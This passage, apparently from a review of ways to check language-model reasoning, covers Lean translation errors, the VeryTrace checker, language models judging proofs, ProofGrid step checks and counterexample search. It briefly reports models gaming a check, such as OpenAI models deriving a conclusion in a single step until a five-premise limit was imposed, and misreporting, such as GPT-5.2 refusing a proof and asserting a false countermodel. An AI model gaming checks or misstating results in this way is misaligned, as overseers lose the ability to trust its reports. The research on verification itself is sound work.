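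*ProofFlow* (2025) measured the errors in translating whole proofs into Lean. In the best setup, 53.3% of steps had no errors. Translation errors caused between 32% and 47% of all steps to fail, depending on the setup, usually because the Lean code was well formed but meant something different from the text. Newer systems should do better, but a person still has to compare the Lean statement with the text.

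### Compiling a trace into states and claims

Much of a trace can be checked without translating all of it into logic. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) converts a chain of thought into a sequence of states, each a list of variables and their values. It also records the claim each step makes and the earlier claims it depends on. If a robot starts at position (3, 4), facing east, the first state records that position and direction, and each move must produce the next state. VeryTrace thus treats the trace as both a derivation and a series of situation models.

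A program checks that no claim relies on a later one, recalculates the arithmetic, and tests every state against rules such as "position ≠ (2, 3)". A language model judges whatever can't be written as a formula, such as whether a claim follows from its premises. If a check fails, the language model that wrote the trace is told which step went wrong and tries again, up to five times.

A language model writes the rules from the problem alone, because if it also saw the trace, it might leave out a rule that the trace breaks. When Zhong and colleagues had a single model handle both the rules and the trace at once, success on small planning tasks fell from 94.7% to 88.4%, although results on family relationships improved slightly.

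The table shows the results when Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking wrote the traces and did all the translating and judging. Chain-of-Verification is a rival method in which a language model writes questions to test its own answer.

| | No checking | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace | Calculations checked by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 81% |
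| Planning a robot's route | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% | 62–71% |
| Family relationships in stories | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% | 3% |

VeryTrace's gain is large in planning but amounts to two of 30 problems on AIME. On family relationships, where a program could check almost nothing, it did no better than its rival. A further test also suggests that the program's checks help. When a language model took them over, the score fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME and from 82% to 77% on the largest planning tasks.

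VeryTrace also raised the AIME score of a weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 3.3% to 26.7%. But Qwen did the checking there too, and it could solve most of those problems by itself, so some of the improvement may have come from its hints.

When VeryTrace checked existing solutions to school mathematics problems, it accepted 9.7% of the wrong ones and rejected 11.4% of the right ones. Longer traces take more work to check because each step needs its own checks, and every attempt at repair requires translating and checking again.

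### Language models as judges of proofs

Often a language model reads a proof and gives a verdict without anyone translating the proof first. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on VerifierBench, a collection of 888 proofs in university mathematics written by language models and labeled by experts with doctoral-level training.

| | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
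|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

The jury of language models in the security study by Li, Ma and colleagues also had difficulty recognizing wrong analyses. Newer systems have replaced the four in the table, and VerifierBench is harder than everyday checking because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a verifier gave inconsistent verdicts. However, the table counts a right verdict as correct even when the explanation is wrong. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs, but its reasons agreed with the experts' in only 55.1% of cases.

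Strict judges instead make the mistake of rejecting correct proofs. In an error analysis, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them over harmless matters such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation. *LemmaBench* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5 rejected a proof after writing that the main argument was correct and that an unjustified remark was never used later.

Repeating the check helps less than one might hope. Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier, which caught 77% of wrong proofs in a test on 94 examples. They then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted only proofs that passed every time. If each run had an independent 23% chance of missing an error, all eight would miss it with probability

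0.23⁸ ≈ 0.000008,

or less than one in 100,000. In practice 15% of the wrong proofs still got through. Some errors evidently escape the same verifier nearly every time, so a different kind of check would probably help more than further repetition.

### Steps that a language model rejects on their own

ProofGrid avoids the uncertainty about verdicts by using formal notation, so that a program can grade every answer. In its 15 tasks, language models write proofs, check them, restore hidden parts and fill gaps. In one version, each step is a statement followed by a list of at most five earlier statements that are supposed to imply it. The proof as a whole is a derivation, but a solver checks each step by looking for a countermodel, a situation in which the listed statements are true and the new one is false. It accepts the step if there is none. The limit of five became necessary after OpenAI's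 models tried to derive the conclusion from all the premises in a single step.

On 300 problems of this type, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct proofs for 72%, GPT-5.2 for 53% and Grok 4 for 48%. Every system solved fewer than 40% of the problems that depend on a hidden counting argument.

Smaller steps are easier to check but make proofs harder to write. Another version allows only three axiom patterns and one rule, modus ponens. In that version, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed nine lines to prove "if A, then not not A", and GPT-5.2 needed 25. Gemini solved 71% of the 200 mostly short problems, and GPT-5.2 solved 39%. On 50 longer problems, they solved 12% and 6%.

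For a checking task, Arkoudas and Batzoglou altered a step in 53 of 300 correct proofs, for example by negating its conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized all 53 as wrong and located the error in 88% of them, but the same model accepted half of the wrong proofs on VerifierBench. Formal notation probably makes the altered proofs easier to check, but the errors also differ. An altered formal step is wrong by itself. Nearly 90% of the wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted on VerifierBench had errors of reasoning or structure, such as an unjustified leap or an unfinished argument. Some of these errors show only when one considers the whole proof.

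Most surprisingly, language models recognized errors they had made in their own proofs. In one such error, GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15". In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred A4 from "if A4, then A10" and A10, which is the pump fallacy. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one faulty step from each flawed proof by nine leading systems, between 58 and 161 steps per system, and asked the system that had written it whether the conclusion followed. Every system rejected every step and gave a suitable counterexample. On average, each rated its own errors between trivial and easy to spot.

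The test included only faulty steps, so a system that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. The counterexamples are still evidence, since anyone can check them. The result suggests a safeguard that takes little compute, which is to give each step to a fresh copy of the language model without the rest of the proof. For propositional logic, a solver is better. Neither check would find a gap that isn't visible in any single step.

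Arkoudas and Batzoglou also summarize the inconsistency in an index,

stability = 1 − ln(1 + 5s) / ln 6,

where s is the share of a system's proofs that contain a step it rejects on its own. GPT-5.2 scores 0.62, which they interpret as a nearly 40% chance that one of its proofs conflicts with its own judgments. That is about twice the true figure. The conflict occurred in 58 of 300 proofs, or 19%, and the logarithm exaggerates small shares. For GPT-5 it occurred in 160, or just over half.

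### Where checks on situation models fail

A program that lists situations can run perfectly and still describe the wrong ones. This one goes through all eight combinations in the pump problem and prints whether the pump is on in those where the tank is filling:

```
from itertools import product

for pump, valve, tank in product([True, False], repeat=3):
    if pump == valve and valve == tank and tank:
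        print(pump)
```

The program prints only one line, "True", so the pump appears to be on in every possible case. The mistake is "pump == valve", which means that the pump is on if and only if the valve is open. The premise is only that if the pump is on, the valve is open, which in Python is "not pump or valve". With both conditionals corrected, the program prints "True" once and "False" twice, and the two "False" lines are the countermodels. The faulty program checks every combination and never crashes, so only someone who compares the code with the premises will notice the mistake.

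For this reason, *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) explains, researchers who use language models to turn questions into programs usually report both how many of the programs run and how many of those give the right answer. The first number is weak evidence that the programs represent the right situations.

How often sampling misses a rare situation depends on the number of runs. Suppose that a dangerous combination of settings comes up once in 10,000 runs on average. The chance that it never appears in 10,000 runs is

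(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Ten times as many runs would reduce this to about 0.005%, but only if the program can produce the combination in the first place.

A false countermodel is far easier to expose than a false claim that no countermodel exists. On one ProofGrid problem, GPT-5.2 refused to write a proof and claimed that the argument was invalid. It listed truth values for 13 facts that supposedly made every premise true and the conclusion false. The argument was valid, so at least one premise must have been false under those values, and checking each premise once would show which.

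An infinite countermodel also needs a proof. The standard counterexample to "every continuous function is differentiable" is f(x) = |x|, which has no slope at 0, but nobody can verify that it is continuous by checking every real number. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li and colleagues have one language model propose a counterexample in words and another write the Lean proof that it works.

Li and colleagues made practice problems for language models by removing conditions from true theorems. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Without the condition "greater than 2", the claim is false, because 2 is a counterexample. Any counterexample to the new claim must violate the removed condition, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. Li and colleagues could therefore give a model partial credit for proving only that its proposed counterexample violates that condition,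 so the models learned something even from problems they could not finish.

They produced about 575,000 candidate problems this way. After training, their system solved 222 of 1,058 textbook problems on the first attempt and 302 within nine attempts. The best existing prover they tested solved 127 on the first attempt. Both of their language models are small, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, so much larger systems would probably do better.

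Lean can accept a proof that doesn't use the proposed counterexample, because the theorem states only that some counterexample exists. Li and colleagues report that their proof-writing model often ignored the proposal. The original claim is false either way, but the explanation in words may be wrong even when Lean accepts the proof. The researchers also thank a reader for pointing out an error in how they had formulated the counterexample target, which Lean could not have caught.

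Counterexamples can help find bad translations and bad proof steps. Li and colleagues collected 3,000 unprovable statements from translations of theorems into Lean and another 3,000 from steps in attempted proofs. Within nine attempts, their system refuted 313 of the translations and 295 of the steps. They report counts instead of success rates because the collections contain some inaccuracies. Still, most of the statements went unrefuted, so a failed search for a counterexample is weak evidence that a statement is right.

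### The checks side by side

The last column of the table covers faithfulness, which checking validity cannot establish. Simulation is a partial exception because the program produces the answer.

| Check | What it examines | What the user must trust | Cost | What it typically misses | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | A formal proof | The kernel, the axioms and the wording of the statement | High to formalize, low to check | A statement that doesn't match the text | None |
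| Complete search of cases | Every situation that fits the premises | The description of the situations and the search program | Up to 2ⁿ cases for n facts | A fact or possibility left out of the description | None |
| Single countermodel | One situation | The description of the situation | One pass through the premises if finite, a proof if infinite | Nothing if it works, but it can't show that an argument is valid | None |
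| Simulation | A sample of situations | The program and its assumptions | Grows with the number of runs | Rare situations and anything the program leaves out | The answer comes from the program |
| VeryTrace | States, calculations and claims | The translation and the language model that judges claims | Several checks per step, repeated after each repair | Errors lost in translation and weak inferences in words | None |
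| Language model as judge | A proof in ordinary language | The judge | One or more readings | Plausible gaps in the argument | None |
| Testing the answer | The final answer only | The test | Low where a good test exists | Right answers for wrong reasons and exploits of the test | None |
| Changing the prompt, trace or activations | Whether the answer changes as predicted | That the change affects only what was intended | Many runs for each influence tested | Influences that nobody thought to test | Some, for the influence tested |
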